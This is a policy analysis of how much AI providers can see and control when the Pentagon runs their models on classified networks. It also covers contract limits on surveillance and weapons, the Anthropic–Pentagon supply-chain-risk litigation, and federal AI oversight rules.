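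An engineer who sits with users can learn things no classifier would record, such as what users are trying to achieve and which answers they have stopped trusting. But the engineer's job is to make the system work for the customer. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon. That makes them badly placed to act as inspectors, even when they notice problems. There may also be too few of them to see more than a small share of what users do.

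Provider employees with clearances would be limited in what they could tell anyone else, because they sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government that still binds them after they leave the job. Breaking it can end a career or lead to prison.

Embedded staff could restore much of OpenAI's ability to find and fix ordinary defects across the air gap. Suppose an embedded engineer notices that the model keeps confusing similar Arabic names written in English letters. She could probably report this to uncleared colleagues once a security officer agreed that the description contained no secrets, and they could reproduce the fault with invented names and fix it in the next model.

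If she discovered instead that an office was using the model to build files on Americans, she probably couldn't tell her uncleared manager, since even saying that a customer had broken the contract might disclose a secret programme. A cleared executive might be able to hear the details if the government agreed that the executive needed to know them. The executive could then press the Pentagon or end the contract, but might not be free to explain the decision to OpenAI's uncleared directors, let alone to the public. Embedded staff are therefore much more useful for finding faults in the model than for exposing misuse by its users.

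### The blacked-out oversight section

The February amendment's "System Oversight" section, which is fully redacted, might set out who reads the alerts, whether OpenAI may block a request, and what happens if the two sides disagree. But the heading is ambiguous, and the section may instead cover how the Pentagon oversees the system, with no role for OpenAI.

OpenAI's choice of what to publish weakly suggests that its contract doesn't give it strong rights to monitor the Pentagon. The company quoted the contract's wording on permitted uses at length, but described the safety stack and the cleared researchers only in its own words. If the contract included strong monitoring rights, quoting them would have been the easiest way to answer its critics, though the Pentagon may have refused to let it publish the clause. The contract text does mention the embedded engineers.

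The released Google and xAI papers contain no oversight section, though one may yet turn up in the unreleased papers on classified use.

### Google, xAI and the question of vetoes

The most specific report about xAI dates from February 2026, when a senior administration official told Axios that one lab had accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. Another source identified the lab as xAI. The report describes what the Pentagon may do with Grok but not what xAI can see. A company could accept every lawful use and still monitor for faults or unlawful uses, though it has one less reason to insist on monitoring if it sets no limits of its own.

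The official expected Google to accept the same standard, but people familiar with the talks said the matter was less clear-cut. Google declined to comment to Axios. It later reached an agreement on classified use, but neither Axios's account nor the released papers show whether it kept any monitoring. Hosting may matter more than the contract, because if an agency runs Google's air-gapped racks itself, Google would probably see only what the agency chose to send it.

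It is also unclear who controls the filter settings for Gemini and Grok on classified networks. Google and xAI lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified work. They may have gone further for classified work, where public-style filters would interfere more often, or they may have left the decision to the integrator.

Neither company seems likely to have a right to veto particular operations. In his January 2026 memo, which the D.C. Circuit quotes, Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials also told Axios that arguing with Anthropic over individual uses, before or after the fact, was unworkable.

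As an example of what the Pentagon feared, Michael told the District Court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, a commander facing incoming missiles would understandably object to having to call. The calls would have given Anthropic a veto and some visibility, but only when the Pentagon chose to call, so the company would not have learned of any use the Pentagon kept to itself.

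### Letting a provider see more without exposing secrets

A provider could get more information without receiving any prompts. An independent auditor with cleared staff, such as a federally funded research centre, could examine a sample of prompts and alerts inside the enclave, then give the provider a short finding that the government had approved for release. The finding might be only that the sampled uses complied with the contract, or that the model had a recurring fault in translation.

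Agencies would object that every extra person who reads intercepts could leak them. The auditor would worry that the agency could steer the sample away from its most sensitive programmes, where misuse would matter most. The audit would be more credible if the auditor chose samples at random from complete logs, but some agencies may not keep complete logs. The auditor would also need lawyers, because a reader can't tell from a prompt alone whether a search of Americans' data was legal.

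The agency could also release totals, such as the monthly number of prompts, refusals and alerts in each category. A provider could then see that a new version refused twice as often as the old one, or that surveillance alerts had jumped. But totals can also reveal secrets. For example, a sudden rise in questions about Caracas in December 2025 would have given Venezuela a useful warning.

Broad ranges and long delays would reduce that risk. The United States already uses this compromise for national security demands for customers' data, under a 2015 law that lets companies publish how many they receive, but only in broad bands. Twitter wanted to publish more exact figures and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023. The precedent suggests that the government can tolerate some totals but will fight over precise ones. A band wide enough to hide an operation could also hide a single serious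 abuse, so totals would be better at showing trends in the model's behaviour than at catching a particular official.

The hardware could also produce a signed record of which software is running. OpenAI could then confirm that the Pentagon had not switched off its classifiers, without learning anything about the prompts. The record would cover only the machines that produced it, and it wouldn't show whether anybody read the classifiers' alerts.

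The deeper objection is about a vendor's power over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, describes the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an important vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". A monthly total gives a company no control by itself, but a company that dislikes what it learns can threaten to leave, and the Pentagon may reasonably see visibility as the first step towards bargaining over operations. The objection is weaker for reports about faults in the model, which the Pentagon should want its suppliers to fix, so it would be easier to start with those reports.

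OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and military officials. The group would be an obvious place to decide what could be shared, but it is unclear whether it has discussed this.

### What each provider can see and do

The table covers classified Pentagon networks only. Each entry gives the kind of evidence behind it.

| Provider | Sees prompts | Sees totals | Can block a request after installation | Can update | Can withdraw |
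|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No (court finding) | Cannot read risk scores (court finding); no view of other use (company statement) | No, apart from refusals already trained into the model (court finding) | Only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon may decline (court finding) | Cannot shut down an installed model (court finding) |
| OpenAI | Unknown; its engineers work alongside users (contract text) | Probably, if it can verify its limits as it says (company statement) | Says it controls the safety stack (company statement); whether the stack blocks requests is unknown | Yes, including classifiers (company statement) | Can end the contract over a violation (company statement); ability to shut down the model is unknown |
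| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A classified network differs most from the public service when a provider withdraws its model. Christakis recounts in *The Anthropic episode* that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Anthropic complied by disabling access to both, which it could do because it controlled that access. A provider that ends a Pentagon contract can recall its engineers and refuse to supply newer models, but an installed copy may keep running until the operator removes it. If OpenAI left over a violation, its model might stay in use for months with the classifiers it had when OpenAI's staff left, assuming the operator kept them on.

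## Contract limits on use and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for hacking operations, for analysing foreign intelligence and for collecting some of it. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, but the Pentagon objected to them so strongly that it removed Claude, the first model it had brought onto its classified networks. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted legally.

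### How a usage policy binds an agency

A usage policy is part of a contract, so it binds only the parties that agreed to it. When an agency buys directly from a provider, as the Pentagon did from OpenAI in February 2026, the agency agrees to the policy. But Anthropic's policy bound the intermediaries that supplied Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, described the company's terms as part of its contract with "our Prime contractor". The limits would bind the agency's analysts only if the contractor repeated them in its own contract with the agency. It isn't publicly known whether Palantir did.

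This arrangement makes enforcement unlikely. If an office used Claude to build files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would first have to find out. Its claim for breach would then normally be against Palantir, not the government, and Palantir would have to confront one of its most important customers on behalf of a supplier.

A provider that did find out could stop supplying the model. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke it, "as with any contract". But the agency would mainly lose future versions. A lawsuit might achieve even less. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears most contract claims against the government, normally awards money rather than ordering an agency to stop what it is doing, and a provider would struggle to show how much the surveillance of other people had cost it.

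Secrecy could also end the case before a judge decided who was right. In 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides of a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft in the position they were in when the lawsuit began, because the courts could not examine the contractors' main defence without exposing state secrets.

A contract limit can have some effect even if no one sues to enforce it. Government lawyers read contracts, and an official who wants a forbidden use may need one of them to approve it. A junior officer who objects to an order can point to a clause, which is easier than making a moral argument to a superior. These effects depend on people inside the agency knowing the terms, so they are weaker when the terms are in a contract between two companies.

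### What the three sets of terms allow

Anthropic gave the Pentagon different reasons for its two prohibitions. On surveillance, it argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may be able to lawfully buy many separate records about an American, and a model could combine such records into profiles of everyone in a city. Anthropic also feared that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". It objected to autonomous weapons mostly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for a job in which a mistake might kill someone.

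Both prohibitions are vague, at least in the short phrases the District Court quotes. For example, a search through ten thousand Americans' phone records could be mass surveillance or a large criminal investigation. A commander would reasonably want to know which before starting, and the obvious way to find out is to ask Anthropic. The Pentagon's complaint about vetoes therefore has some basis, even if Anthropic never wanted to approve individual operations.

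In a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of January 9, 2026, tells officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This removes the provider's own limits, leaving it no say over uses that Congress has not addressed. According to Axios, other model makers accepted this standard and only Anthropic refused.

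OpenAI's agreement starts from the same standard and adds conditions.

| | Anthropic's terms | The January 9 memo | OpenAI's published clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | Whatever the law allows | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since March 2, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Whatever the law allows | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
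| Other decisions | No further limit known to have been in dispute | Whatever the law allows | No taking over of high-stakes decisions that already require a human's approval |
| Can the Pentagon loosen the limit alone? | No | Yes, where the limit comes from its own rules | Probably yes for weapons; less clearly for surveillance |

### Reading OpenAI's clauses

OpenAI published extracts from its contract on February 28, the day after signing. OpenAI says the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores, but the clauses are narrower than these three "red lines".

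The weapons clause forbids using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the clause doesn't apply. The Pentagon's own directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban them, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The word "independently" narrows the clause further. A model that proposes targets to an officer, who approves each one after a few seconds, arguably isn't directing anything independently.

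OpenAI's third red line has the same weakness. The contract reserves a decision for humans only if it already requires a human's approval "under the same authorities". If no rule requires a person to approve additions to a watchlist, the clause would allow the model to make them.

The February text bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Almost all government monitoring has some constraint, such as a time limit or a supervisor's signature, so read literally, the ban covers very little. The clause also requires compliance with the Fourth Amendment and the main surveillance statutes, which rule out a good deal but would have applied anyway. The word "private" left another gap, because data brokers sell location records from people's phones, and a government lawyer could argue that information anyone can buy isn't private.

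After critics noticed such gaps, OpenAI announced additional wording on March 2. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", and the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is probably the most valuable sentence in the published contract, because agencies can often buy such data legally and OpenAI seems to have obtained a limit that goes beyond the law.

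The Pentagon could still argue otherwise, because the new clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws". Those words could be read to exempt any surveillance that the law permits, in which case the clause forbids nothing new. The sentence about purchased data makes this reading less plausible, because that sentence would have little purpose if it covered only data that the Pentagon was already forbidden to buy or use. If the dispute ever reached court, a judge would probably prefer a reading that gives the sentence some effect.

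The word "intentionally" is a bigger loophole. Suppose the analyst looking for a foreign smuggling ring loads a thousand intercepted messages, and three hundred turn out to be from Americans. The analyst did not intend to monitor Americans, even if the model summarises every message and links the senders to one another. Intelligence rules have long allowed agencies to keep some of what they collect incidentally. But Anthropic had warned about something close to this, a model that gathers more about Americans than its user intended. OpenAI's wording covers deliberate spying but not this incidental collection.

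The clause also protects only "U.S. persons and nationals". In intelligence law, a U.S. person is mainly a citizen or permanent resident, so the clause would not protect a foreign student in Ohio.

### Whether the contract freezes today's law

OpenAI says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow the current standards even if later ones were looser. If true, this would answer much of the criticism of the weapons clause. The published text supports the claim for one document, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09), which it cites by its date of January 25, 2023.

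But the dated citation is in a sentence about testing autonomous systems. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive to require less human control, its contract with OpenAI might still require the testing specified in the 2023 version, but the Pentagon could argue that the ban on independent control of weapons had narrowed.

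The surveillance clauses are no better in this respect. They mention the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years only identify the statutes. Congress has amended both many times, and presumably neither side meant to bring back the 1978 version. A contract that refers to "applicable" laws and directives normally means whichever ones apply when the question arises. (The February text also gets the name of the 1978 act slightly wrong, which suggests hurried drafting.)

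OpenAI says its contract keeps current law in force for the Pentagon's use even if the law later changes. The company released only extracts, so the unpublished text could contain a clause that does this. Publishing that clause would have been the quickest way to convince critics. Without such a clause, the Pentagon or Congress could probably loosen most of OpenAI's limits without the company's consent. The most likely exception is the March 2 wording on purchased data.

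### From office software to an ultimatum

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over GenAI.mil, the unclassified staff platform. According to the District Court, the two sides were discussing adding Claude to it in fall 2025 when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's memo had not yet made that term a general requirement. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and weapons.

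Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael spent the next three months exchanging emails and draft clauses. On January 15, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. He also made the argument publicly in an essay that month, calling for "bright red lines" against the misuse of AI within democracies. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted another supplier.

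The Maduro raid took place that same January. In his March 2 memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use that its terms "clearly permitted". He probably meant the executive's question about the raid, though neither court names the operation. The District Court found it undisputed that, before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to that use.

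So both sides apparently agreed that the contract allowed what the military had done. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless describes "a dispute" over whether the prohibitions barred the use, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". The District Court's account is more convincing because it rests on specific testimony, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. Still, an official who learned that a supplier was asking about a live operation might well have wondered what it would do if it objected to what it learned.

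Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from anyone affiliated with the military. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that the military could not do without it.

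Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He said that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations" and that it could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. President Trump announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

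### Two designations and two lawsuits

OpenAI signed its agreement on the same day. It said it opposed the designation and had asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms. Anthropic and the Pentagon kept talking. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth had formally declared the company a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The two sides might still have settled later that day, but the designation was already in force.

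Hegseth had used two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary keep a risky supplier out of the military's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 act on supply-chain security and lets the head of any agency bar a supplier's information technology. Challenges to orders under the second law must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one there and one in California.

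The first rulings went opposite ways. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In her order, reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company, and that Hegseth's announcement would have barred a business from being a defence contractor if its customer-service chatbot ran on Claude. The D.C. Circuit refused a similar request on April 8. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

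By then the government had softened part of its position. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers told the California court that the § 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for the military's own systems. Hegseth had announced a far broader restriction on February 27.

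### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. She also set aside the § 3252 designation because Anthropic did not fit the law's definition and the Pentagon's reasons did not support its decision.

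Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it. The District Court found that Congress wrote the provision in 2010 out of concern about attacks through global supply chains, and that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic had disagreed openly about a contract and had no access to its models once the Pentagon installed them.

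The Pentagon's conduct also made its fear hard to believe. It kept negotiating after the designation, and agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos. The law requires a finding that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which measures the Pentagon had considered. It could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Judge Lin stressed that it was free to choose any AI vendor.

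Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also lost its claims against some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only temporary steps. According to Anthropic, the government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but it is not clear whether the government has appealed the August judgment.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling and Judge Henderson's dissent

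Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under § 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They relied largely on the wording of the 2018 act, which refers to "any person" rather than "an adversary" who may "subvert" a system. The act covers the risk that such a person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, take data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use.

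Anthropic argued that the list describes hostile acts, so "manipulate" must mean something hostile too. The majority disagreed. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, the judges took "manipulate" to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". They considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

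Under those definitions, Anthropic controls the product's design by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the refusals deny the user a function. The D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion", and that the recent dispute had left the Pentagon uncertain what Claude would do next. This reasoning also answers Anthropic's best technical argument, that it cannot change a model after delivery. The statute covers design and production as well as operation, so each new version that Anthropic trains with restrictions would seem to count as a new manipulation, even if the company never changes the old one.

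Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, concluded that the 2018 act did not authorise the Pentagon's action. In passages quoted by CCIA, she read the act as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She relied on the same rules of interpretation as the majority, and on the law's legislative history. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor poses a certainty of manipulation, not just a risk, if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) notes that she did not reach the First Amendment because she had decided the case on the statute.

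The majority's textual argument has merit, because Congress had the older law available and chose broader words in the newer one. But the majority's definition of "manipulate" would cover nearly every software company. For example, a word processor that stops working when its licence expires also controls a function and denies it to the user. Such a company's only protection would be that an agency head must find a national security need and find that no milder measure is reasonably available, and judges defer heavily to those findings.

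The government had used the word more narrowly. Its lawyer Eric Hamilton told a court that the worry was that Anthropic, "instead of merely raising concerns and pushing back", would "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Hamilton was contrasting manipulation with open disagreement, a distinction that the D.C. Circuit's reading largely removes.

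### Speech or contract?

The two courts considered much the same events but reached opposite conclusions about the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw no causal link between the two. According to the opinion, as quoted in Reason, Anthropic campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, while the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million during the same period. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Judge Katsas dismissed Hegseth's remarks about "virtue-signaling" as rhetoric around a contract dispute.

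The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone did not cause the break, but it does less to explain why the government went beyond ending the contract. Michael's memo says that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin treated this statement as close to an admission of retaliation. Her reading seems the better one, because a company's interviews do not change how its model works. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, while the Pentagon's anger about publicity helps explain the label and the attempt to make contractors cut ties.

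The courts also differed over when Anthropic should have been heard. The California court held that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, while the D.C. Circuit accepted prompt notice and a hearing of its objections afterwards. The 2018 act lets an agency delay notice when there is an urgent national security interest. It is hard to see why the matter was urgent, since the Pentagon had negotiated with Anthropic for months and gave itself six more to remove Claude.

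On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) supports Anthropic's reading of the statute, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats.

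The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These cases were chosen because the court stepped in, so they are weak evidence of how often it declines, and appeals courts grant very few such petitions. But a split panel, a conflicting ruling in California and an unusually broad definition make this petition a better candidate than most. Predictions about the dispute have a mixed record so far, as Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, were right about only one of the two designations.

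### Who should decide what the military may do

Americans elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that writes the laws governing them, but they don't elect Anthropic's board. If every supplier set its own limits, an officer using five models might have to follow five sets of rules, some written by people with no battlefield experience. Other countries' armies would not have that problem. Thayer, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to one that becomes essential to military operations and then keeps control over lawful uses.

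This is a strong argument about who should have the final say, and Anthropic itself conceded that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions. It is a weaker argument against all contract limits. A manufacturer can tell the Air Force that an engine is unsafe above a certain temperature without being accused of vetoing military decisions. Anthropic's claim that Claude is too unreliable to choose whom to kill is partly a warning of this kind. The company weakened that defence by also saying that it would not abandon its "deeply held values", which is a moral position rather than a technical one. Still, former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief on Anthropic's side, so not everyone who has run the armed forces sees such limits as a threat to command.

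Elections are also a weak check on things that voters cannot find out about. On a classified network, a contract clause may be the only limit that anyone outside the government helped to write. That is a reason to include one, but it may not restrain the agency much, since the provider usually can't see whether the agency obeys it.

The case for letting a company limit the government's use of its model seems stronger for surveillance than for weapons. When a weapon kills the wrong people, someone outside the government usually learns of the deaths, even if the model's role stays secret. People under surveillance normally never find out. They are also the voters who are supposed to oversee the officials watching them, so letting those officials alone set the limits is risky. On weapons, the Pentagon has a better claim to decide because it is responsible for its own soldiers, as long as it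 takes the company's warnings about reliability seriously.

Either way, the principle is a better reason for finding another supplier than for designating the first one a security risk. Early in the dispute, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* repeated policy analyst Dean Ball's observation that the government had not given any Chinese AI company this designation.

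### What the rulings mean for another provider

A provider that wants limits today has to base its plans on the D.C. Circuit's ruling, because every challenge to a § 4713 order goes to that court. Judge Lin's decision concerns the other statute and does not bind other judges. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Pentagon can respond to a limit it dislikes by using § 4713, as it has already done successfully. Other agencies have the same power.

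A provider can still refuse to sell. Selling first and arguing later, as Anthropic did, is riskier because by then the government depends on the model and can describe the provider's reluctance as a danger. Getting the Pentagon to accept a limit at the start offers only partial protection, because the Pentagon may later reject it. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for classified work despite the company's two prohibitions, then later found them intolerable. It could also change its mind about OpenAI's wording on purchased data.

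The ruling also gives companies an incentive to make themselves less able to enforce their own terms, since Judge Henderson's phrase "willing and able" suggests that doing so could reduce their legal risk. The D.C. Circuit pointed to trained refusals, the limits most likely to work inside an enclave, when it described how Anthropic controls Claude. A clause the provider cannot enforce is legally safer because it controls nothing in the product, but an agency can ignore it much more easily.

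Most companies will probably prefer OpenAI's approach, which accepts all lawful uses, restates existing law as a set of limits and asks for one or two real additions. They may also negotiate more quietly. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Outsiders know about Anthropic's two prohibitions and OpenAI's clauses largely because the companies argued in public. In a quieter dispute, a provider could give up a limit on surveillance without anyone outside the negotiations learning that it had asked for one.

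An excluded company can also lose more business than the exclusion requires. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* includes advice from lawyers at Blank Rome that contractors should consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which goes further than the exclusion requires. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It was large enough to survive such losses and to fight in two courts at once. A startup with one government customer probably could not, so it would have a strong reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon proposed.

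## Oversight bodies and rules inside the executive branch

Much of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon refers to rules the government wrote for itself. The clauses OpenAI published require intelligence work to comply with Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". A company that accepts "all lawful uses" without such clauses depends even more on the government's own rules. The president or the defence secretary can rewrite many of these rules without asking Congress. In June 2026, President Trump cancelled the most detailed set that applied to AI on classified networks.

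### The civilian AI rules and their exemption

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its director, Vought (2025), issued the current version, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which officials call M-25-21. It treats AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in ways that reflect real conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil liberties. The agency must stop any use that can't meet these requirements.

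These rules would suit the analyst's smuggling case. If officers arrest a man because a model picked his name out of a thousand messages, the model's output has affected his rights. A proper impact assessment would have made the agency ask how often the model picks the wrong name, which security approval doesn't require.

OMB memorandum M-25-21 excludes AI that an agency uses "as a component of a National Security System". The companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, also exempts AI that an agency acquires for use in such a system, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The Biden administration's versions had the same exemption, as Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) notes. According to a footnote in M-25-21, these systems fall under other policies, such as the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy,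 the intelligence community's AI ethics principles and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

The exemption depends on the system the AI is part of, even when the task is ordinary. Suppose a Pentagon office uses a chatbot to rank job applicants. On an unclassified personnel system, M-25-21 would probably require testing and an impact assessment. If the office moved the same chatbot to a Secret network, the memorandum would require neither.

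The Pentagon has to follow the risk practices on its ordinary unclassified systems. GenAI.mil is probably one of these, but it is unclear how the Pentagon labels the platform, and an IL5 cloud can also hold unclassified national security systems. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the practices even on unclassified systems, though Vought encourages them to.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a risk practice that would seriously impede critical operations, but must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency normally has to publish a summary. Most agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to include a use when in doubt, but it excludes AI in national security systems or "within the Intelligence Community". A researcher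 can therefore look up how a civilian department uses chatbots, but no comparable public list exists for a classified enclave.

### The 2024 framework and its cancellation

From October 2024 to June 2026, a separate set of rules covered the systems that OMB exempts. President Biden ordered these rules in National Security Memorandum 25, and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) supplied the details. The framework prohibited some uses outright, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights and removing humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

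For high-impact uses, agencies had to test the system, assess its risks and keep people in charge of it. These uses included classifying someone as a national security threat to inform decisions about their liberty, so the rules would probably have covered the analyst's search. Each year, agencies also had to compile an inventory of these uses, and their oversight officials had to report on their own work.

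Agencies mostly checked themselves. An agency's own chief AI officer could grant waivers, and the inventories were not public. But an inspector general or a congressional committee could have asked for the agency's inventory. Without one, an investigator has to find out which models an agency uses before asking whether it uses them properly.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but agencies adopted the framework to fulfil a section of Biden's memorandum, so it is almost certainly part of the "associated guidance" and no longer in force.

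Under NSPM-11, agencies may not use AI for censorship, give it an ideological slant, or use it for surveillance that is unlawful or that nobody has authorized. The surveillance ban adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal and officials can authorize the rest. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties but doesn't specify what they have to do. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum has no framework like its predecessor's. Nobody can sue to enforce NSPM-11, because it expressly creates no legal rights.

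The administration argues that its predecessors imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption. Inventories and assessments do take time, and an agency can complete them without improving anything. But the administration could have left the old rules in place until new ones were ready. NSPM-11 gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until September 3, to issue a policy for AI in national security systems. The policy must include reporting requirements and should resemble M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". It could therefore restore impact assessments on classified networks or omit them as inappropriate.

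No such policy appears to have become public by early December 2026. The officials may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without publishing it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex by the same date, so even a complete set of new rules could be partly secret.

The White House has set a firmer standard for computer security than for AI. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* sets cybersecurity requirements for national security systems that are "equivalent to or exceed" those for other federal systems, so an exemption from civilian rules doesn't have to mean weaker rules. A similar requirement for AI would have ensured that an agency checked a model at least as carefully on a Top Secret network as on a civilian one.

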